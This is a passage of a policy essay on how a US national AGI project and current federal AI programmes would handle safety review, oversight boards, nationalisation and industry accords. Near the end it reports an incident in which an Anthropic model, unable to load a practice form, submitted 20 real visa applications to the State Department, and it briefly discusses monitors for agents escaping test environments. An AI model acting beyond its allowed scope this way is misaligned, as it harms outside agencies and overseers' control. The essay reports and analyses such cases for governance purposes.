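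The law entitles the DNFSB to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. But in a letter to Congress in July, its only remaining member, Lee (2026), listed eight requests that the Energy Department had refused in six months and called the board's difficulties with access "the most significant in its history". The department had stopped letting the board's staff listen to a regular call about safety problems at the weapons sites. These difficulties prevented the DNFSB from reviewing the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas.

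The department justified its refusals partly by saying that some material was preliminary or internal and that some concerned facilities outside the DNFSB's remit. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) links the refusals in Nevada to a memorandum that the department's leaders issued in March. In April, Lee (2026) asked the energy secretary either to meet the outstanding requests or to refuse them formally, but she had received no answer by July. In late November, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) covered the missing records, which include schedules of highly hazardous work.

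Lee also wrote that the department had cooperated fully for most of the past three decades. The arrangement can therefore work for a long time, but it seems to depend on leaders who want it to work. An AGI board would be stronger because the project would need its vote. The Energy Department can carry on while the DNFSB waits for documents, but the AGI board could refuse to approve a training run until it had seen the evidence. If the law allowed no exceptions, empty seats on the board would also stop the project.

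Congress knows about the refusals because the law requires the DNFSB to report them every six months. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't give her board this duty, though it would be valuable and take little effort to add.

Dismissal is a harder problem, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of other commissions with executive power can probably be dismissed in the same way, although the Court did not rule on them. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) is less cautious and lists the NRC, the other model for the AGI board, among the commissions affected.

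A veto looks much more like executive power than the DNFSB's advice does, so the authority that makes the AGI board useful may also make its members easier to dismiss. Lawyers could still argue that the Court's examples of executive power involve action against private parties, whereas this board would mainly control a government project.

Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but the effect would depend heavily on how the law counts votes. Suppose three of the five members support a training run, two oppose it, and approval requires two-thirds. If the law counts only members in office, the president could dismiss the two opponents and the run would pass 3–0. If it requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the dismissals wouldn't help until the Senate confirmed at least one new supporter. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say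 how to count the votes.

A president arguing for speed would probably rely on intelligence about China. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the office that produces this intelligence to be strictly separate from the teams that build AGI, so that those teams can't exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. She suggests that the office could be part of the Defense Department. If that department also ran the project, the same secretary would be responsible for the intelligence office and the AGI teams.

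### Can anyone make the safety case?

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't think developers could estimate the risks of models much more advanced than those of 2025 the way engineers estimate the risks of a nuclear reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but there are no comparable figures for how often an AI system will deceive its operators. In principle, researchers could understand a model's internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour, or prove mathematically that it is safe, but nobody can yet do either for a frontier model.

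Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should keep to the standard anyway, and accepts that pauses are "likely to be necessary". Her rules would delay AGI until the science improved. Hogarth's Island had the same difficulty in 2023, but Hastings-Woodhouse states it openly and says the project should prepare for it.

A government that spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a race would probably not obey rules that might stop it. The more likely failure is that the board would lower its standards. Because the board would both set the acceptable level of risk and judge whether a safety case met it, its members could approve a weak case without breaking any rule. Congress could set a maximum risk by law, but the board would still have a lot of discretion without a reliable way to measure the risk.

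Reviewers would also fall behind if AI did most of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up, which would deprive the project of much of the advantage that Aschenbrenner expects from automated research.

### Would the power to pause help a saboteur?

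Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges in a footnote that a spy could stop a training run by pretending to be worried about safety. She offers an alternative in which staff could only request a pause, and the audit or risk-monitoring team would quickly decide whether to grant it. She considers it more cautious to let staff stop a run immediately, because nobody can rule out a model becoming uncontrollable within hours or even minutes. Senior staff would have to approve any pause longer than an hour, which limits what a saboteur could do.

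That seems a sensible compromise. Developers regularly save a model's progress during training, so an hour's pause delays training only slightly, and a spy with this much access could do more harm by quietly corrupting the data than by pausing the run. Repeated false alarms could still waste days, and she suggests no limit on them. Engineers pausing too rarely may be a more common problem, because anyone who wrongly stops an expensive run will be remembered for it, and many might prefer to wait for someone else to act.

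### Designs with more independence

*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would have the government pay separate companies to work only on safety measures, such as secure environments for testing models and tripwires that detect dangerous behaviour. It points out that much safety research happens inside the organisations racing to build AGI, and that spending on safety is tiny compared with the $109.1 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Staff at a separate company could deliver bad news without contradicting their own managers. In a national project, however, the government would pay both the builders and the safety companies, so the safety companies would need a budget that the project's leaders could not cut.

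Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further by changing who owns the project. It favours an international project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and limits the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. An American president could not dismiss board members appointed by other governments, which would remove the main weakness of Hastings-Woodhouse's board. But the project would have to trust several countries' security services, and the United States would have to share control of a technology it might be able to build alone. The United States would have more reason to agree if it needed something from its partners, such as the most advanced chipmaking machines, which are made by only one company, based in the Netherlands.

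## Proposals to nationalise the AI companies

Hastings-Woodhouse assumed that the government had already centralised AGI development. Other writers have discussed how the state would first take control of the privately owned AI companies. In 2026 that question moved from essays into ordinary politics. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading AI companies, and that he had been warning other executives about it for six months.

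People use the word "nationalise" for at least five different steps, which would put safety decisions in different hands.

- In a seizure, the state takes a company's assets or shares without the owners' consent. Officials then appoint the managers who decide whether a model is safe enough to train or use.
- In a forced merger, the government makes rival developers combine, much as in Aschenbrenner's joint venture of contractors, and shareholders may keep their stakes. One management makes decisions that several used to make separately.
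- Under compulsion, a company keeps its owners and managers but has to fill certain government orders. It still runs its own safety tests, though it may lose the power to refuse a customer or a use.
- With an equity stake, the government's influence depends on the rights that come with the shares. Non-voting shares bring in money and give no say. The "golden share" that Washington holds in U.S. Steel does the reverse, since it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. An AI version could cover large training runs.
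- Under soft nationalisation, the company and several government agencies share the safety decisions, and outsiders may struggle to find out who made one.

### What the Defense Production Act can do

The Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, comes up in most of these discussions. The original 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. The Act still gives the president powers over orders and scarce materials, and lets the president finance suppliers and demand information from an industry. It also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, which could help rival developers pool their work.

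None of these powers transfers a company to the state. President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes for public use.

It is unclear whether the government could use the Act to force a developer to remove a model's restrictions. Suppliers must accept priority orders only for what they normally sell, so a company could argue that a model retrained to perform forbidden tasks is a different product. The government could reply that the retrained model is the same product on different terms.

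In October 2023 President Biden used the government's power to demand information for safety review. His executive order required companies planning very large training runs to tell the Commerce Department about the runs, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could restore the requirement without the government owning any part of the companies, but the public would see the reports only if the department published them.

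### Ackerman's call for seizure and Altman's remark

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take full ownership of the AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), a column from 30 October, starts by arguing that the public has no view into the companies and can only wonder whether their staff are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. A senior Anthropic researcher has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while many people suspect that such forecasts serve to inflate share prices.

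Ackerman also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would have regulators block a model's release only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. He unfairly reads this as permission to cause any smaller harm, when a threshold for one government power doesn't make lesser harms lawful. But a private company was still proposing how much risk the public should bear before the state could step in.

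Many readers took the column as a call to bail out the companies. Three days later, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners of "a weapon of mass destruction" should get nothing for it. He calls their control of AI "a sovereignty question" and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take it from them. He also wants the American left to get comfortable with taking industries away from oligarchs.

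The argument about sovereignty doesn't depend on any particular statute, and someone who believes the companies' own warnings has good reason to ask why they should own the technology. The legal basis for seizure is much weaker, since the Act no longer allows it and the Constitution requires payment. Because the Act is a defence law, using it would probably also tie the companies more closely to what Ackerman calls the "Security State", and he already objects to their place in it. Seizure alone wouldn't let the public see inside the companies, and outsiders would see even less than they do today if officials classified the test results.

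OpenAI's Sam Altman has been much more tentative. Futurism quotes him as saying he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* dates the remark to around the beginning of March 2026, just after the Pentagon had turned against his rival Anthropic. The technology journalist Casey Newton inferred that Altman did not want a takeover, at least for now.

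The remark is notable because Altman's company would lose the work. But it is a passing thought that does not cover classification, safety review or public accountability. A "government project" could mean a secret laboratory like Los Alamos or a civilian agency like NASA, which runs much of its programme in public.

### Public laboratories and public shares

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) offer a more developed plan. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors give up on them. The teams that develop models would become something like a national laboratory under Congress. The data centres would run like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices.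 The government would limit training according to its costs and benefits for the public. Researchers would aim at useful products and give up on AGI, so the plan would nationalise the companies without starting a national AGI project.

Schneier and Sanders promise "more rigorous oversight" by Congress and models that are open and transparent, but they don't propose classification rules, safety tests or an independent evaluator. The comparison with national laboratories doesn't settle these points, because Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons in secret while other laboratories publish most of their research.

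One of the proposals' foreign examples is Switzerland, where public institutions released the weights and training data of a model called Apertus in 2025. Apertus was far less capable than the leading commercial models, so publishing it carried little risk. Publishing a frontier model the same way would be much riskier.

Schneier and Sanders would also bring salaries into line with the civil service and let unhappy staff leave. The new laboratory might then lose many of the people able to check its models. Some readers of Schneier's blog had a more basic objection. They would not trust the present administration to run such a laboratory for the public good.

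Other proposals would give the public shares in the AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes it as a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock. Sanders argued that humanity's collective knowledge had made AI possible and that humanity should share in the wealth. The same week President Trump said his team would look into public stakes in AI companies, which he called "a partnership with the American public". If the shares carried votes, a 50% stake could let the government replace a company's directors, and through them the executives who approve a model's release, but it would not set a standard for testing models.

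The critics had different worries. Brown (2026), in *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*, called the senator's plan "frighteningly authoritarian" because of the control it would give the federal government. Mike Bloomberg had similar fears about President Trump's plan, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist cited by Buntz, expected foreigners to distrust a partly state-owned American AI company, as Americans distrust the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. In September, BOL News' *Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI firms* reported that even Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered "I hope not" when an interviewer asked about government stakes.

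Kalash (2026) gives the best answer to these worries in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*. He reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, and he notes that a company might like this idea because a government may hesitate to investigate a company it partly owns. He would therefore put any stake in a separate public fund, with few or no votes, and independent of every ministry that regulates or buys AI. Independent regulators and courts would enforce safety rules on all companies, including any in which the public held a stake.

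Kalash also suggests that a developer that takes public money or computing power should offer something in return, such as safety testing or access for researchers. The developer would place its safety documentation in escrow, where a third party would hold it until an agreed event, such as the developer's failure. Regulators could then read a bankrupt company's test records while its models remained in use. He doesn't cover classified work, where the fund and the escrow agent might both need clearances. But he does separate the people who profit from a model from those who judge its safety, which few plans for a national project do.

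### Control by degrees

Kalash thinks nationalisation has already begun, if the word includes subsidies, government stakes and security vetoes. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted something similar in their 2024 essay *Soft Nationalization*. They considered a takeover modelled on the Manhattan Project unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. There was no nuclear industry to take over in 1942, whereas the AI companies of 2024 had enormous private investment, tens of thousands of workers and customers throughout the economy.

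Cheng and Katzke expected officials to meet each new security worry with whatever measure seemed sufficient, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. Regulation would gradually become control, with no clear boundary between the two. The events of 2026 fit this forecast better than the idea of a single grand project. The government set up classified cyber tests, made Anthropic suspend access to a model, talked about buying shares and signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

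For safety review, the advantage of the gradual route is that rival developers survive and a later government can reverse one measure without undoing the rest. The drawback is that nobody has to plan the review as a whole. If one agency required a clearance for everyone who handles model weights, a developer's outside evaluators might lose their access the next day without any official deciding to end external evaluation or Congress voting on it.

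### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought looked at the opposite case, a full merger, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). They compared one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would end the race between Western developers, which tempts each of them to skimp on safety. How much this would improve safety depends on whether rivals also push one another to be safer, and on whether regulation could slow them down without a merger. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave time for caution, but a government project might also alarm the Chinese government into speeding up.

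They are just as unsure about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them. But it might be large enough to have as many weak points as several companies combined, and it could attract bigger attacks sooner. The government could also help several companies protect themselves, so the right comparison is with a well-defended group of companies, not with the poor security of 2024.

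They are more confident about the effects on power. A single project would have no Western rival with comparable systems to limit its power. The rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly can withhold its product or charge what it likes. The project would also be closer to the US government, which would weaken the separation between those who build the most capable systems and those who command the army and the police.

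Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of merging AGI efforts into a single project is very unclear. They tentatively think it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, and they reject the idea that a merger is inevitable. Because they are so uncertain, they would rather people worked on making either arrangement go well than pushed for a single project.

An advocate of merging could answer that having several companies creates more chances for a dangerous system to escape, and that one company might get so far ahead that power would be concentrated anyway. Hadshar and Davidson accept that the second point matters to their argument. Still, their worry about concentrated power seems well founded, and it applies to evaluation too. An outside tester turned away by one company can work with another and show what a proper test looks like, but would have no alternative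 if a single national project refused.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government came closer than before to forcing a leading developer to change its terms. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using the company's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September the Pentagon demanded the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

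In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* quotes the Washington Post's report that he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and force the company to share its technology. Officials also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would lose it other defence business. The first threat implied that the armed forces needed Claude, while the second implied that they had to be rid of it. Both make sense only if the Pentagon objected to the restrictions on Claude's use and not to the model itself.

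After Anthropic refused, Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, and Hegseth made the designation formal in early March. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Such labels usually apply to foreign adversaries, and Thubron notes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive one.

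Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August. She held that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

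On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This second law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did so when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, regardless of its motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute and not to punish the company's views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that openly enforced a restriction officials disliked.

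Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

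The dispute is good evidence that this administration will not let a supplier limit lawful military uses, and that it will do much more than cancel the contract of one that tries. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to much more than the two disputed limits. Developers train models to refuse many kinds of requests for safety reasons, including requests for help with biological weapons. If motive is irrelevant, an official could call that training "manipulation" too, although the official would still have to show a risk to national security.

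The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is much weaker evidence about safety review, because it concerned two limits on how the military could use the company's models, rather than a dangerous test result, a delayed release or access for an outside evaluator. One limit was partly a judgement about safety, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The other was about civil liberties. The Pentagon had also worked under Anthropic's usage policy for months before it objected, and the administration later insisted on caution when it made the company suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration seems to accept limits it chooses more readily than limits a company imposes. A customer may also fairly say that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces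 operate within the law.

The dispute shows what nationalisation would remove. Anthropic could refuse, lose the contract and stay in business, and its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion by the time of the ruling. It could also sue, and its lawsuit made the Pentagon explain its reasons to judges and made much of the negotiation public. The head of a government laboratory who refused the same order would probably just lose the job, with no contract to enforce and little basis for a lawsuit.

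### Approving private systems instead of building them

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would give the state power over AI without having the state build any. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. The pause would start immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules.

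After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill would also ban systems that showed warning signs of superintelligence, such as deceiving people, modifying their own functions or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

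In this arrangement, the people who approve a system would not have built it and would gain nothing from its success. Vacancies in the department would prolong the pause, the opposite of their effect at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. There would be less protection against political pressure, because although a board of experts would give independent scientific advice, the secretary who headed the department would be a member of the president's cabinet. If Congress also passed the senator's stock tax, the government would own half of the companies whose models it had to approve, which is the conflict of interest that Kalash warns about.

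The definition of superintelligence is also hard to apply. Sanders and Casar's early one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a definition that would have banned AGI as well. Their later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to systems that exceed people in most domains. Under the later wording, a company could build a machine that equals people if it showed none of the banned warning signs, but tests would have to distinguish it reliably from one that is slightly better.

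The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gives the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, though some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it. A common objection is that China would continue while American companies stopped. The sponsors would address this by seeking an international ban, a task Sanders compares to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

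The ban might not stop the government from building superintelligence itself. According to the sponsors' summary, it applies to any "person or entity", but American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, and it is unclear whether "entity" includes it. If Congress wants to rule out a national project as well, it should name federal agencies and their contractors in the law.

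## What the US government has set up

The US government has set up several AI programmes since late 2025, but none of them is a national AGI project. Their official texts cover AI for scientific research, safety promises by companies and coordination between agencies. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025 and which the Department of Energy runs.

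### The Genesis Mission

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order printed in the Federal Register, directs the mission to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Its main tool is the American Science and Security Platform, which joins the national laboratories' supercomputers to cloud computing and the government's huge collection of scientific data. The department is to use that data to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. It must also review which robotic laboratories AI could direct. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls the platform "closed-loop". An agent might propose a new alloy, a robot would make and test it, and the agent would use the result to choose the next experiment.

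The order never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It describes a "race for global technology dominance", much as the US-China Commission did, but its goal is to solve problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The platform must also support large-scale model training, so a later president could use it as a starting point for an AGI project. The Hamiltonian Journal complains that the mission cannot draw on the private sector's capacity to scale up, so such a project might be modest.

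The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which the Energy Department and its laboratories grew out of. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) compared the effort to the Apollo programme instead, and McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that officials were using both comparisons. The two projects were nearly opposite in their openness to outside scrutiny, since the Army hid the bomb from most of Congress while NASA broadcast the Moon landing live. Genesis doesn't closely resemble either, because the order sets up no secret site and provides no new money, and much of the work depends on what Congress chooses to fund.

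### Access and reporting under Genesis

Genesis is much more open to outsiders than the projects that Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers described. Companies, universities and other partners can join through cooperative research agreements or as users of a laboratory's facilities. Students can join through fellowships, and the president's science adviser is supposed to look for opportunities to work with other countries. The energy secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and policies on who owns a discovery that an AI system helped to make.

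In return, outsiders have to accept "the highest standards of vetting" and the rules on classification, privacy and export controls. The order applies existing classification rules and doesn't create a new level of secrecy. Unclassified research on battery materials could therefore stay fairly open, while work with nuclear weapons data would still require security clearances. The order also protects trade secrets, so a company could keep details of its model from other partners even if they aren't classified.

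The order's "Evaluation and Reporting" section requires an annual report to the president on the platform's capabilities, links between laboratories, users, research results, partnerships and any further powers the mission needs. The report doesn't have to cover safety, and the order doesn't require anyone to evaluate an AI model. The nearest thing to a safety review is an instruction to examine, by July 2026, what technical and operating standards robotic laboratories would need.

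This omission matters most in biotechnology, where an agent that designs experiments and a robot that performs them could together make something dangerous. The laboratories' own safety rules still apply and may be strict enough, but the order names no independent reviewer to check whether they are. It also gives nobody the specific job of stopping a model that behaves badly. That decision would presumably fall to the Energy Department, which in the same year refused to give records to the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons sites.

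In December 2025 the department announced partnership agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific challenges, six more than the order required. Under the order's timetable, the secretary was to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform, on at least one challenge, by 21 August 2026, and the first annual report was due on 24 November. The secretary doesn't have to publish that report or send it to Congress, so outsiders depend heavily on what the department chooses to announce.

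### "Super intelligence" as an official name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order changed the government's term for AI, although its title suggests a programme to build superintelligence. The change applies to letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not part of the law.

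According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that federal law already gives to "artificial intelligence". That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so it could include a spam filter.

The order provides for no safety review and imposes no duties on AI companies, but it might make later laws harder to write. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", which could modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. A legislator who wanted to restrict systems far more capable than people would then have to distinguish them from the other systems the government calls by almost the same name.

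### What six companies promised

The same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of safety commitments. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

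The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has any faults fixed;
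- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The accord covers training, which is an advance. The government's voluntary tests of cyber capabilities mostly take place in the weeks before release, but several of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were still training or testing their models.

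The auditor's independence is much less certain. The quoted commitments don't define "independent", and each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, but American law makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them, and a public oversight board inspects the audit firms and can fine them. The AI accord includes a similar committee but no body to inspect the auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may fill part of this gap.

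The auditor's task is also narrower than a full safety evaluation, because the auditor only has to find out whether the controls "are operating as intended". Suppose a company has a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever an agent tries to leave its test environment. An auditor could discover that the alarm often fails, but wouldn't have to ask whether the company had set the alarm at the right level or should have trained such a capable agent at all.

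None of the four layers involves publication, so a company could keep the auditor's entire report confidential without breaking its promise. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Nobody outside the company can stop a training run either. According to Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" but acknowledged that it was not legally enforceable.

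The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on common standards. These would make the audits easier to compare, but Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and a voluntary accord can't exempt anyone from antitrust law.

The follow-up meeting on 3 December produced firmer dates. The companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, form their internal teams and announce how they would put the controls in place. According to CNA, however, they have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, so an auditor who started work in December might have no agreed minimum to audit against for the first month. That delay is minor if the standards turn out to be demanding, but the companies appear to be writing the standards themselves,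 and the White House called them "internal standards".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of senior officials, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. According to Financial Express's *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force will not function as an AI research laboratory.

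The Super Intelligence Force's main task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from the first formal meeting, on 15 October, which would make the report due in mid-February 2027. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". That last subject is the closest the Force has come to addressing whether people can control advanced AI. According to a White House account that Stan cites, those at the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

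Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead the working group on the accord, so they are responsible for following it up. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also spoke of a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members or explain how it would work.

The Force's first case involved an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications to the State Department while trying to complete a test. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and found no damage to its systems, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

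The Force responded by telling companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and put Michael in charge of designing a system for reporting hacks, breaches and other failures. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton cites the visa case as a reason to consider making reports mandatory.

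STL.News found nothing in Trump's announcement that gave the Force broad powers to regulate or enforce, so calling it a "cop on the beat" exaggerates its powers. A duty to report would therefore need the authority of an existing agency or a new law. The Force could still be influential because it answers directly to the president and his chief of staff, and some of its leaders run agencies that can investigate companies.

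Michael is an awkward choice to receive the reports because the Pentagon buys AI from several of these companies and is fighting Anthropic in court. A company that reports a failure would be informing a customer and possibly an opponent. American aviation solved a similar problem in the 1970s by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect pilots' confidential reports for the agency that does. An AI reporting system designed that way would probably receive more reports of near misses. But a more neutral agency might lack the Pentagon's staff and secure networks for handling a serious attack.

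The Force could also make outside scrutiny harder. Its chairman leads the intelligence agencies, so incident reports could easily end up in classified channels even if companies submitted them unclassified. Some secrecy would be reasonable, because a detailed report might show criminals how to repeat an attack. But independent researchers studying why AI agents exceed their instructions would need at least a public summary of the incidents, which the Force has not promised.

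In November the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will pursue foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse or compromise American AI. That may protect models from theft, but it isn't a review of how they behave.

### Cooperation instead of regulation

The administration's first argument for this approach is speed. In its June order on testing frontier models, the White House credited American leadership in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to models before release, while the final version asked for 30. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive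 order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance said again at the signing of the accord that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

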